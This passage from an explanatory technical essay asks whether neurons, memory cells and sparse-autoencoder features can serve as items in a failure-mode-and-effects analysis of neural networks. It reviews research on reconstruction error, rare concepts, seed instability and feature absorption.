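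An analyst who can't tell a part's function from a drawing might break the part and see what changes. Interpretability researchers do this through ablation, in which they switch off an internal unit or fix its value. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's version of this method on a microprocessor, whose workings engineers understand completely.

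Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for the simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two.

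By the usual logic of such experiments, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and one game depends on an operation that the others don't use while starting up. Measurements of activity can be misleading in a similar way. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly related to brightness.

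In FMEA terms, the experiment filled in the end-effect column for three tasks and left the function column empty. It also provided little information about the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary, since a relief valve would seem just as unnecessary in a test where the regulator always worked. Researchers could make the same mistakes with the two neurons above. A researcher who deletes neuron 2 and tests only dangerous requests will call it a danger neuron, one who tests only French text will call it a French neuron, and one who tests only recipes will conclude that it does nothing.

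Jonas and Kording themselves warn against generalising from processors to brains, and their tests were crude because they only checked whether a game started. They suggest that removing parts would tell researchers more if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a neural network because they can choose its inputs freely. But the chip's designers could expose the wrong conclusion by explaining what each transistor was for, and a neural network has no designers who know what each of its parts is for.

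### Hardware faults

Physical parts do work as items when the fault is physical. A network's weights and activations sit in computer memory, where radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied what happens then. Convolutional networks are a common design for recognising images, and a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. The researchers, most of them at Intel, define risk in a way that resembles criticality in FMECA, summed over the types of fault:

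P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

Risk = Σ P(loss) × severity

Researchers flipped one random bit at a time in three standard image classifiers. A correct answer became wrong, with no error message, in 1.8 to 2.4% of trials with a damaged weight and 1.3 to 1.6% of those with a damaged activation. Almost all the silent errors from damaged weights came from the highest bit of the exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. Weights are close to zero, so this bit is normally 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, which turns 0.01 into about 3 × 10³⁶.

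Numbers of that size are easy to detect. Geissler and colleagues recorded the range of activations on ordinary training images and inserted checks that flag anything outside it. The checks caught about 99% or more of the silent errors in every network, though in one network nearly a fifth of the alarms about damaged activations were false. Setting the out-of-range values to zero cut silent errors by a factor of more than 38, to 1% of cases or fewer, even with ten flipped bits at once.

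Geissler and colleagues graded the severity of errors on traffic camera images. They counted an error as critical if the network mistook something for a less vulnerable class, such as a pedestrian for empty background. Damaged weights most often made the network report a car, which was usually harmless, while damaged activations most often made it report background, which was always critical.

A memory cell meets the conditions that a neuron does not. Its function is to hold the number stored in it, so an engineer can say exactly when it has failed and repair it by loading the number again. Random flips start in single cells, and engineers can inject them one by one to measure their effects. This definition of a fault, which *When Neurons Fail* shares, assumes that the trained values are correct. If training has left a network unable to recognise a pedestrian in a wheelchair, every cell still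 holds the number stored in it, and the activations will probably stay within the range that the checks allow.

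## Sparse-autoencoder features and the computation they leave out

To write a row about pedestrians in wheelchairs, an analyst needs a unit that represents something the network has learned, which a memory cell does not. The most developed candidates are learned features. Each is a direction in a layer's activation space, together with a number for how strongly it is active on a given input. Researchers find these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary.

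Unlike neurons, learned features don't automatically meet the coverage condition. They come from a separate network that only approximates the activation, so the analyst has to check how much of the activation the sum of the features leaves out and whether the missing part matters.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, give the basic form in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

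z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts the vector b_pre from the activation, and the decoder adds it back. Each row of W_enc measures the activation along one direction, and each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Because of the ReLU, a negative entry in b_enc sets a threshold that the corresponding measurement must exceed for the feature to be active.

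Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂ over all neurons. The second is the sparsity term, which penalizes using many features at once. Researchers choose λ to balance the two. Without some limit on activity, an SAE could reproduce any activation with directions that mean nothing, because its dictionary has far more directions than the layer has dimensions.

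Penalising the sum of the strengths also weakens features that should be active, so the reconstruction comes out too weak. The TopK variant of Gao and colleagues avoids this by keeping the k largest measurements and setting the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active features and leaves the squared error as the only loss. The JumpReLU variant gives each feature a learned threshold θ. Measurements above θ pass through unchanged, lower ones become zero, and the penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also describes BatchTopK, which shares a total number of active features across a batch of inputs so that some inputs can use more than others.

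To illustrate the differences, suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: (0.6, 0.8) for a dangerous request, (0.8, −0.6) for French and (−1, 0) for cooking. Let b_pre be zero. The activation (3.4, 3.2) then has projections of 4.6 on the dangerous-request direction, 0.8 on the French direction and −3.4 on the cooking direction.

| Threshold rule | Danger | French | Cooking | Reconstruction | Squared error |
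|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 0 | (2.7, 3.1) | 0.50 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 | (2.76, 3.68) | 0.64 |
| JumpReLU with θ = 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0 | (3.4, 3.2) | 0 |

The ReLU version finds both concepts but underestimates their strength. JumpReLU reproduces the activation exactly, though with θ = 1 it would give the same result as the TopK row. TopK gets danger right but drops French, leaving a reconstruction error of (0.64, −0.48), which is exactly 0.8 times the French direction. The French concept is still in the activation, but it is now part of the reconstruction error instead of the list of features.

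### Variance explained and loss increase

Researchers usually report how good a reconstruction is as the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean activation‖²)

A score of 0 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. If the average activation in the example is zero, the TopK version explains 97% of this activation, since the squared error is 0.64 and the squared length of the activation is 21.8. But if a later layer uses the French direction to choose the language of the reply, the missing 3% contains all the information that determines that choice. Squared error depends on how large a component is, but later layers may respond strongly to a small one.

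The second measure captures this. Researchers run the network with x̂ in place of x and record how much its own prediction error, the loss L = −log p, goes up. To get a percentage, many of them compare this increase with the damage done by deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstruction) / (L_deleted − L_original)

This percentage makes the dictionary look better than it is, because a network with a whole layer's activation set to zero produces near-nonsense. Suppose a network's loss is 2 normally, 12 with the activation set to zero and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 98.2% of the loss, but an increase of 0.18 can be the difference between a good model and a much weaker one. Gao and colleagues therefore ask how much computing power it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the network running on the reconstruction.

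Several experiments show that explained variance can be a poor guide to what the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that at one site in GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance. Changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first position in the text.

Shi and colleagues also discuss a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues in which the opposite happens. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into a part built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and the remainder. The first part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Shi and colleagues found no replication of the report,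 which covers the developer's own unreleased model versions. Gurnee and colleagues also didn't test whether an SAE would miss the small part.

Artificial data allow a more direct check because researchers know the right answer. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features. When all directions were equally frequent, two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary. Real activations may be easier to decompose, but a good reconstruction evidently doesn't show that the dictionary contains the right parts.

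### Measured values for large models

The best-known dictionaries date from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on the measure that compares its reconstruction with deleting the activations. On their own measure, GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

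For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of three sizes on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues report that each explained at least 65% of the variance. The largest had 34 million features, but Gao and colleagues note that only about 12 million of them were ever active after training.

Both results concern a single layer. An analyst who wanted items for the whole network would need a dictionary at every place where the network stores or changes information, and errors could build up across them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* found no public attempt to do this for any model as of January 2025. Shi and colleagues estimate that producing one open collection of over 400 dictionaries for Google's small Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

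Larger dictionaries reduce the error but seem to approach a limit. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4 in which one part shrinks as the dictionary grows and another depends only on k, the number of features active at once:

limit = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

For k = 32 the limit is about 20% of the variance, and for k = 128 about 18%. A similar fit to dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which Shi and colleagues reproduce, gives the unexplained share as 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317. That share is 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million, and it never falls below 18.6%. The limits from the two fits are close even though the models, layers and kinds of SAE differ. Both fits extrapolate from the dictionary sizes that researchers tried, and a different method might leave less variance unexplained.

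Work in 2025 and 2026 has improved the training recipes but has not shown that the gap has closed. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report mixed results against JumpReLU on the increase in Gemma 2 2B's loss. Shi and colleagues collected published measurements of what the features leave out in 2026, and the only figure among them for variance explained in a commercial model is still the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers have since turned to measures based on attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another. In a 2025 study of an 18-layer model with 10 million features across its layers, 39% of the influence on the output, weighted by strength, passed through error nodes, which represent whatever the features failed to reproduce.

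### What the remainder contains

An SAE's error would matter less if it were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on open SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted linear formulas on 150,000 of them to predict the SAE's error from the original activation, and checked the predictions on the rest.

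Across the dictionaries, a linear formula accounted for 70 to 95% of the variation in squared error between tokens. Simpler predictors, such as which word was being processed or how large the activation was, did much worse in most layers. The error itself, which has a direction as well as a size, was harder to predict, and linear formulas accounted for 15 to 72% of its variation.

Engels and colleagues split the error into a part that a linear formula can predict and a part that it can't. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries got larger, which suggests that it includes concepts the SAE has not yet learned. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size at every dictionary size they examined, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers, it shrank a little.

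A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. The first SAE's features also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated measure of interpretability. Both parts raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part can't be dismissed as noise that the network ignores.

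Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the unpredictable part. A slower, more careful search for the best features for each activation cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Features from the preceding parts of the network predicted between 4 and 14% of that part. They suggest that some of the error may consist of nonlinear combinations of concepts, which an SAE of this kind can't learn at any size. Gao and colleagues had suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might cause the limit.

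Other omissions come from the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a condition under which training can settle on a dictionary that lacks a concept. If the concept varies widely while each existing feature is inactive, it can stay in the reconstruction error, and small adjustments to the dictionary will not capture it.

For an FMEA, the most useful finding is that larger dictionaries reconstruct mostly the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. Since x and x̂ are both available, an analyst can compute the error on any input and flag the inputs where the list of features is least complete. This warning signal belongs in the worksheet's detection column. However, the error measures only how much is missing, so a large error on an input about chemistry could involve a hazard or a detail of punctuation.

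### Why rare concepts come last

Training minimises the average error over all tokens, so the benefit of giving a concept its own feature is roughly

average saving = (how often the concept occurs) × (squared error removed when it does)

Suppose one concept occurs in 1 token in 100 and another, equally strong when present, in 1 token in 10 million. A feature for the common concept reduces total squared error 100,000 times as much as a feature for the rare one. Splitting the common concept into two finer features would still reduce it 1,000 times as much as a first feature for the rare concept, even if the split removed only 1% of the common concept's squared error. A dictionary of limited size will therefore usually fill up with refinements of common concepts before it represents rare ones.

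The results match this arithmetic. Templeton and colleagues studied families of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In Engels and colleagues' summary, they found that how often a concept occurs predicts whether a dictionary learns it. When Korznikov and colleagues made some of their artificial directions much more frequent than others, the dictionaries recovered 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

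A training method that makes large dictionaries practical may make the rarest concepts harder to represent. Many features stop activating during training, up to 90% in some of Gao and colleagues' tests. They count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they train dead features to model the current reconstruction error. This cut the share of dead features in their largest dictionary to 7%. But a feature for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not activating in any given 10 million tokens. The procedure would usually treat such a feature as dead and could retrain it to represent something else.

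This is a serious problem for an analyst looking for rare hazards, because an FMEA includes a failure that happens once in ten million operations if it can kill someone, while the average loss gives the same event almost no weight. Frequency in the SAE's training text can also be a poor guide to frequency in use, because attackers choose their requests and can ask a chatbot about a nerve agent a thousand times in a day.

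Sometimes an SAE has no feature for a rare concept because the network, which was also trained on an average loss, doesn't represent the concept either. In that case the dictionary has missed nothing. But an SAE can also miss something the network does represent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations with a chatbot did. The model's refusals existed in both cases, so whether they appeared on the list depended on the researchers' choice of text.

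Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in models trained to predict chess moves, where researchers can list the properties of the board in advance. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well single features identify those properties, while simple classifiers trained on the same activations to detect each property scored 0.98. The activations contained most of the information, but the dictionaries had only partly separated it out.

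Researchers can train a dictionary to capture more rare concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work that does this by sampling the relevant text more heavily, or by changing the objective to give more weight to the inputs with the largest errors. Another method divides the features among frequency ranges chosen in advance. In an artificial test with 128 concepts, it recovered all of them when the chosen ranges covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they didn't. These methods suit hazards that the analyst has already thought of. An analyst can collect text about each subject on a list of known dangers, but the concepts behind an unforeseen failure would still be among the last learned.

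### Whether the remainder can be an omitted item

MIL-STD-1629A allows omissions that the analyst names and justifies, so a defender of learned features could list "reconstruction error at layer 20" as an omission and continue the analysis. Engineers routinely omit parts this way. For example, they don't analyse the paint on a gas cylinder because they know that it doesn't hold pressure and that a scratch in it won't hurt anyone.

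The reason for leaving an item out of the analysis has to show that the item can't cause a serious failure or that another row covers it. For the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, a small share of the variance is not enough, since the 3% in the worked example decided the language of the reply. Removing the remainder at a single layer of GPT-4 undid the benefit of 90% of the training computation, so the analyst can't claim that it has no effect on the output. Shi and colleagues also report that removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted a set of features that researchers had picked out to explain how a model handles grammar.

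The analyst could instead give the remainder a row of its own. The coverage condition would then hold, because the learned features' reconstruction and the remainder, or error, add up exactly to the activation. But the entry in the function column would be "whatever the learned features do not do". The analyst can't derive a failure mode from that, so the row has the same weakness as a single row for the whole model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the same objection to error nodes, which it describes as containing "everything else".

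A test can sometimes justify omitting, for a particular hazard, the part of the activation that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Suppose the analyst runs 10,000 dangerous requests through the original network, then runs them again with the reconstruction in place of the activation. If the network makes the same decision to refuse or comply on all 10,000, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the omitted part changes the decision on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of this kind. If any decisions differ, the omitted part contains some of what controls refusal, and the analysis has to include it.

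Such a result would justify leaving the remainder out of an analysis of refusals, at that layer and for similar requests. It would provide little evidence about requests that an attacker has designed to differ from the sample, or about hazards that nobody has tested. The engineer can omit the paint on the cylinder without these limits because of what paint is, but nobody has an equivalent description of the remainder.

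### Training on the effect on the output

Instead of justifying the omission, researchers can try to make the remainder less important. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that ordinary SAEs aim at the wrong target because they reward accurate copies of an activation whether or not the network uses what they copy. Their end-to-end SAE passes its reconstruction through the rest of the network, whose weights stay fixed, and compares the final predictions:

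loss = KL(predictions with the reconstruction, original predictions) + φ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. When an SAE is trained to minimize KL, reconstructing a large component that later layers ignore does not lower the loss.

With this method, a reconstruction could lead to the right output by a route through the later layers that the original network doesn't take, and an analyst who traced failures along that route would misdescribe the original network. Braun and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small, where activations in later layers differed from the original ones much more than they did with an ordinary SAE. They therefore trained a third version with an added penalty for differences in all the later layers. The three SAEs below come from the same layer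 of GPT-2 small, whose normal loss is 3.139.

| What the SAE learns to match | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The network's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the later layers' activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The third version needs about half as many active features as the ordinary SAE, does slightly less damage, and keeps activations in the later layers about as close to the originals. A worksheet based on it would have fewer rows, each more likely to concern something that affects the output. Training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long.

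The remainder has a smaller effect, but it is still there. A loss increase of 0.125 means that the network gives the correct next token about 12% less probability on average (geometric mean). Braun and colleagues also used small models, so their results don't show how much the method would help with GPT-4 or its successors.

End-to-end training doesn't help much with rare hazards, because it averages the difference in predictions over ordinary text. If the reconstruction changes the network's answer on one request in ten million, the loss barely changes, however dangerous the answer. As with an ordinary SAE, the training text would have to include enough such requests. Braun and colleagues also report that the version trained only to match the output learns different features from different random seeds, so it may be hard to identify the same feature from one worksheet to the next.

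## Whether the same features return when training is repeated

The identity condition requires an item number to refer to the same item from one worksheet to the next. A learned feature's number is its position in the dictionary. But SAE training starts from random values, which are generated from a number called the seed. If a second run with a different seed produces different features, the number identifies a feature of that run rather than a part of the network.

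Salay and colleagues worried that retraining a network would change its internal units. Seed experiments on SAEs are an easier test, because researchers keep the network fixed and retrain only the SAE. Any difference between the two dictionaries then comes from the extraction method.

### Matching the features of two dictionaries

Each run puts its features in a different order, so researchers compare every direction in one dictionary with every direction in the other. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

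cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many researchers count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.03, so 0.7 is far above chance. Matched directions can still differ greatly, because at a cosine of 0.7 about half the squared length of one direction (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) is perpendicular to the other.

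Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose feature A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65, because pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. They call a feature shared if it gets the same partner whether they compare encoder or decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

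### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the neurons of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. An analyst who built a worksheet with one row per feature from one of the Llama SAEs could reuse about 39,000 of its 131,000 rows for the other.

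Many of the features that don't return have a clear meaning. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict well where the feature would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in the other eight. The curve they fitted levels off above zero, so more runs would probably keep producing new features.

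The share of features that return depends on how researchers train the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more features active at once, and more overlap after longer training. SAEs that penalise the sum of feature strengths were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of this kind had found more than 90% of features shared on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google's open dictionaries for Gemma 2 all started from the same seed, so the similarity that other researchers found between dictionaries for neighbouring layers may partly come from the shared seed.

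Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This is compatible with the 30% for Llama, because GPT-2 is much smaller, the dictionary has an eighth as many features, and the test ignores the encoder.

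Unstable features also mattered less and were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable or unstable features, using four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Switching off the unstable ones still harmed the reconstruction and the network's predictions much less. Automatically written descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, while descriptions of stable features mentioned phrases much more often.

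This evidence doesn't justify ignoring unstable features when analyzing rare hazards. A feature active on 0.18% of tokens responds about once in 550, far more often than a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, and the measure of influence was again an average over ordinary text.

Longer training doesn't remove the instability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features fell at first as training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off at about 8%.

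### The same plane with different directions

A feature can fail to return even when the second dictionary contains the same information. Suppose part of a layer's activation lies in a plane, with points spread evenly in all directions. One run learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Even though strengths can't be negative, either set can represent every point in the plane, yet the two sets have no direction in common.

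| Point in the plane | Features active in run 1 | Features active in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0°: 1 | 60°: 1 and 300°: 1 |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 0°: 1 and 120°: 1 | 60°: 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0°: 0.58 and 120°: 1.15 | 60°: 1.15 and 180°: 0.58 |

Both dictionaries reproduce every point in the plane exactly with at most two active features. Each direction in run 1 is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in run 2, so the highest cosine similarity between the runs is 0.5. At a matching threshold of 0.7, no feature from run 1 returns in run 2, although both dictionaries represent the same plane.

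Rotating the directions by 60 degrees leaves the average error and the average sparsity unchanged, so the training loss is the same for both runs. The worksheets would still differ. In run 1, losing the 0° feature deletes the point (1, 0) completely. No single failure in run 2 does that. Losing the 60° feature, for example, leaves (0.5, −0.87).

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known directions. They placed 80 of the directions freely and confined the other 20 to one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but directions in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing from run to run.

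Similarly, unstable features in GPT-2 occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the subspace that fits them in one run fits the unstable features of other runs almost as well. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this accounts for every unstable feature.

### Larger dictionaries contain different features

Dictionary size, like the seed, is an arbitrary choice. When the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They regard such splitting as fairly harmless, because an analyst can find both features and treat them as a group.

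Absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature also contained some of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as much as the general feature, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. When the researchers removed that part from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on how the model spelled the word.

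The sparsity term in the loss causes absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions p and c of length 1, and both are present. Two separate features need a total strength of 2. A single feature along p + c needs a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41 and reproduces the activation equally well. Since "short" never occurs without "starts with S", training can use the single feature whenever "short" is present and leave the general feature inactive. In an artificial test with four known concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the general feature was inactive exactly where the specific one was active.

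A cosine test can also miss absorption. If one run learns p and c separately while another learns p and the combination of p and c, the general feature has a cosine of 1 with its counterpart, and the combined feature has a cosine of 0.707 with c, just enough to count as a match. Both features have returned by the decoder test, but the general feature is active on "short" in only one of the runs. An analyst using a feature for "dangerous request" would need to know whether it is inactive on a particular poison that has its own feature.

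Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. They tested only spelling, where the right answer is easy to check, so the rate for concepts such as danger is unknown.

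Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete, and atomic (indivisible). They added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the change in reconstruction error. They took a drop in error to mean that the smaller dictionary had lacked the feature's information, and a rise to mean that it already represented that information. For GPT-2 small, they classed 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, including one that represented "make sure", as having no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size.

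To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary with 49,152 features. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four directions on average, drawn from a new list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. Given only such a breakdown, a language model picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The second SAE left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and acknowledge that they didn't include the largest dictionaries.

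In an FMEA, each part should belong to an assembly above it, though analysts can choose where to stop dividing the system. They can list a valve without listing its spring. Features from a larger dictionary don't always fit under those from a smaller one in this way. If a small dictionary has three features for colours and three for shapes, a larger one can reduce the number of active features by learning all nine combinations. "Blue square" then belongs under both "blue" and "square", and the analyst has to decide which assembly's row should record the next higher effect.

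### When directions can be recovered

Theorists have found conditions under which an SAE or a similar method must find the directions that generated the data. All of these conditions restrict how concepts occur. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* requires that each input contain few concepts, that different concepts seldom occur together, and that their directions be well separated. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit where almost every input contains at most one concept. The condition on co-occurrence fails in cases of absorption, because "starts with S" occurs whenever "short" does.

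*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) considers networks trained to predict labels that depend on sparse underlying variables. It proves that dictionary learning on such a network's activations can recover the individual variables if the variables' directions meet a condition that prevents different sparse combinations from looking alike. An analyst can't check directly whether a language model's concepts meet such conditions without the true list of concepts.

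Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by asking only whether two independent runs must agree. Agreement for them means nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths on every input, apart from the order and sign of the features. Their main condition is

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary, δ is a small number, and z is any list of strengths for features that two observed inputs use between them. The condition excludes near-duplicates. Take two features of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9, and let z be 1 for one and −1 for the other, which represents swapping them. Then ‖z‖² is 2 but ‖Dz‖² is only 0.2, so the swap hardly changes the reconstruction and training has little reason to prefer either. With a cosine of 0.1, ‖Dz‖² is 1.8 and the swap causes a large error.

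Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same directions and reach the same accuracy but activate different features on some inputs. For example, if a dictionary contains all six directions in the plane, one encoder can represent (1, 0) with the 0° feature and another with the 60° and 300° features together. Their redesigned SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs and agreed more from run to run, which suggests that part of the instability comes from avoidable design choices.

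Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, trace the instability to the training objective, which considers the activations of one layer and ignores how the network transforms them. They describe the passage through the layers as a process in time, in which a list of functions Ψ of the activation x changes according to

Ψ(next x) = A × Ψ(x) + B × u

where u is the information that attention brings in from other positions. The eigenvalues of the matrix A are the factors by which certain patterns grow or shrink at each layer. If Ψ contains enough functions for the equation to hold, the eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Dhor and Chen prove that the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as many samples halve it. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, the measured exponent was −0.506, close to the predicted −0.5.

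SAE training doesn't require features to satisfy an equation of this kind, and Dhor and Chen conclude that differences between runs result from the structure of the objective. This goes further than their proof, which shows only that SAEs lack a property that would guarantee recoverable eigenvalues. A method without that guarantee could still give stable results.

Eigenvalues would be easy to identify again in a later worksheet, but they are hard to interpret, so an analyst who entered the patterns belonging to them as items would have little to write in the function column. Dhor and Chen write that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". They tested a model on a task in which it has to work out who receives something in a sentence. Deleting eight of the eigenvalue patterns removed 25% of the model's preference for the right name, while deleting the eight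 directions with the most variance removed 60%. Their method also classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as different systems.

### Using only the features that recur

One remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the features that most of them contain. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from their runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Its features scored slightly better on an automated measure of interpretability (0.85 versus 0.82), but the dictionary did a little worse on two other benchmarks.

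This compares well with attempts to make a single run more stable. An SAE trained with a penalty on the sum of its feature activations had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with about 10% for a TopK SAE at similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance, while the TopK SAE explained 89%.

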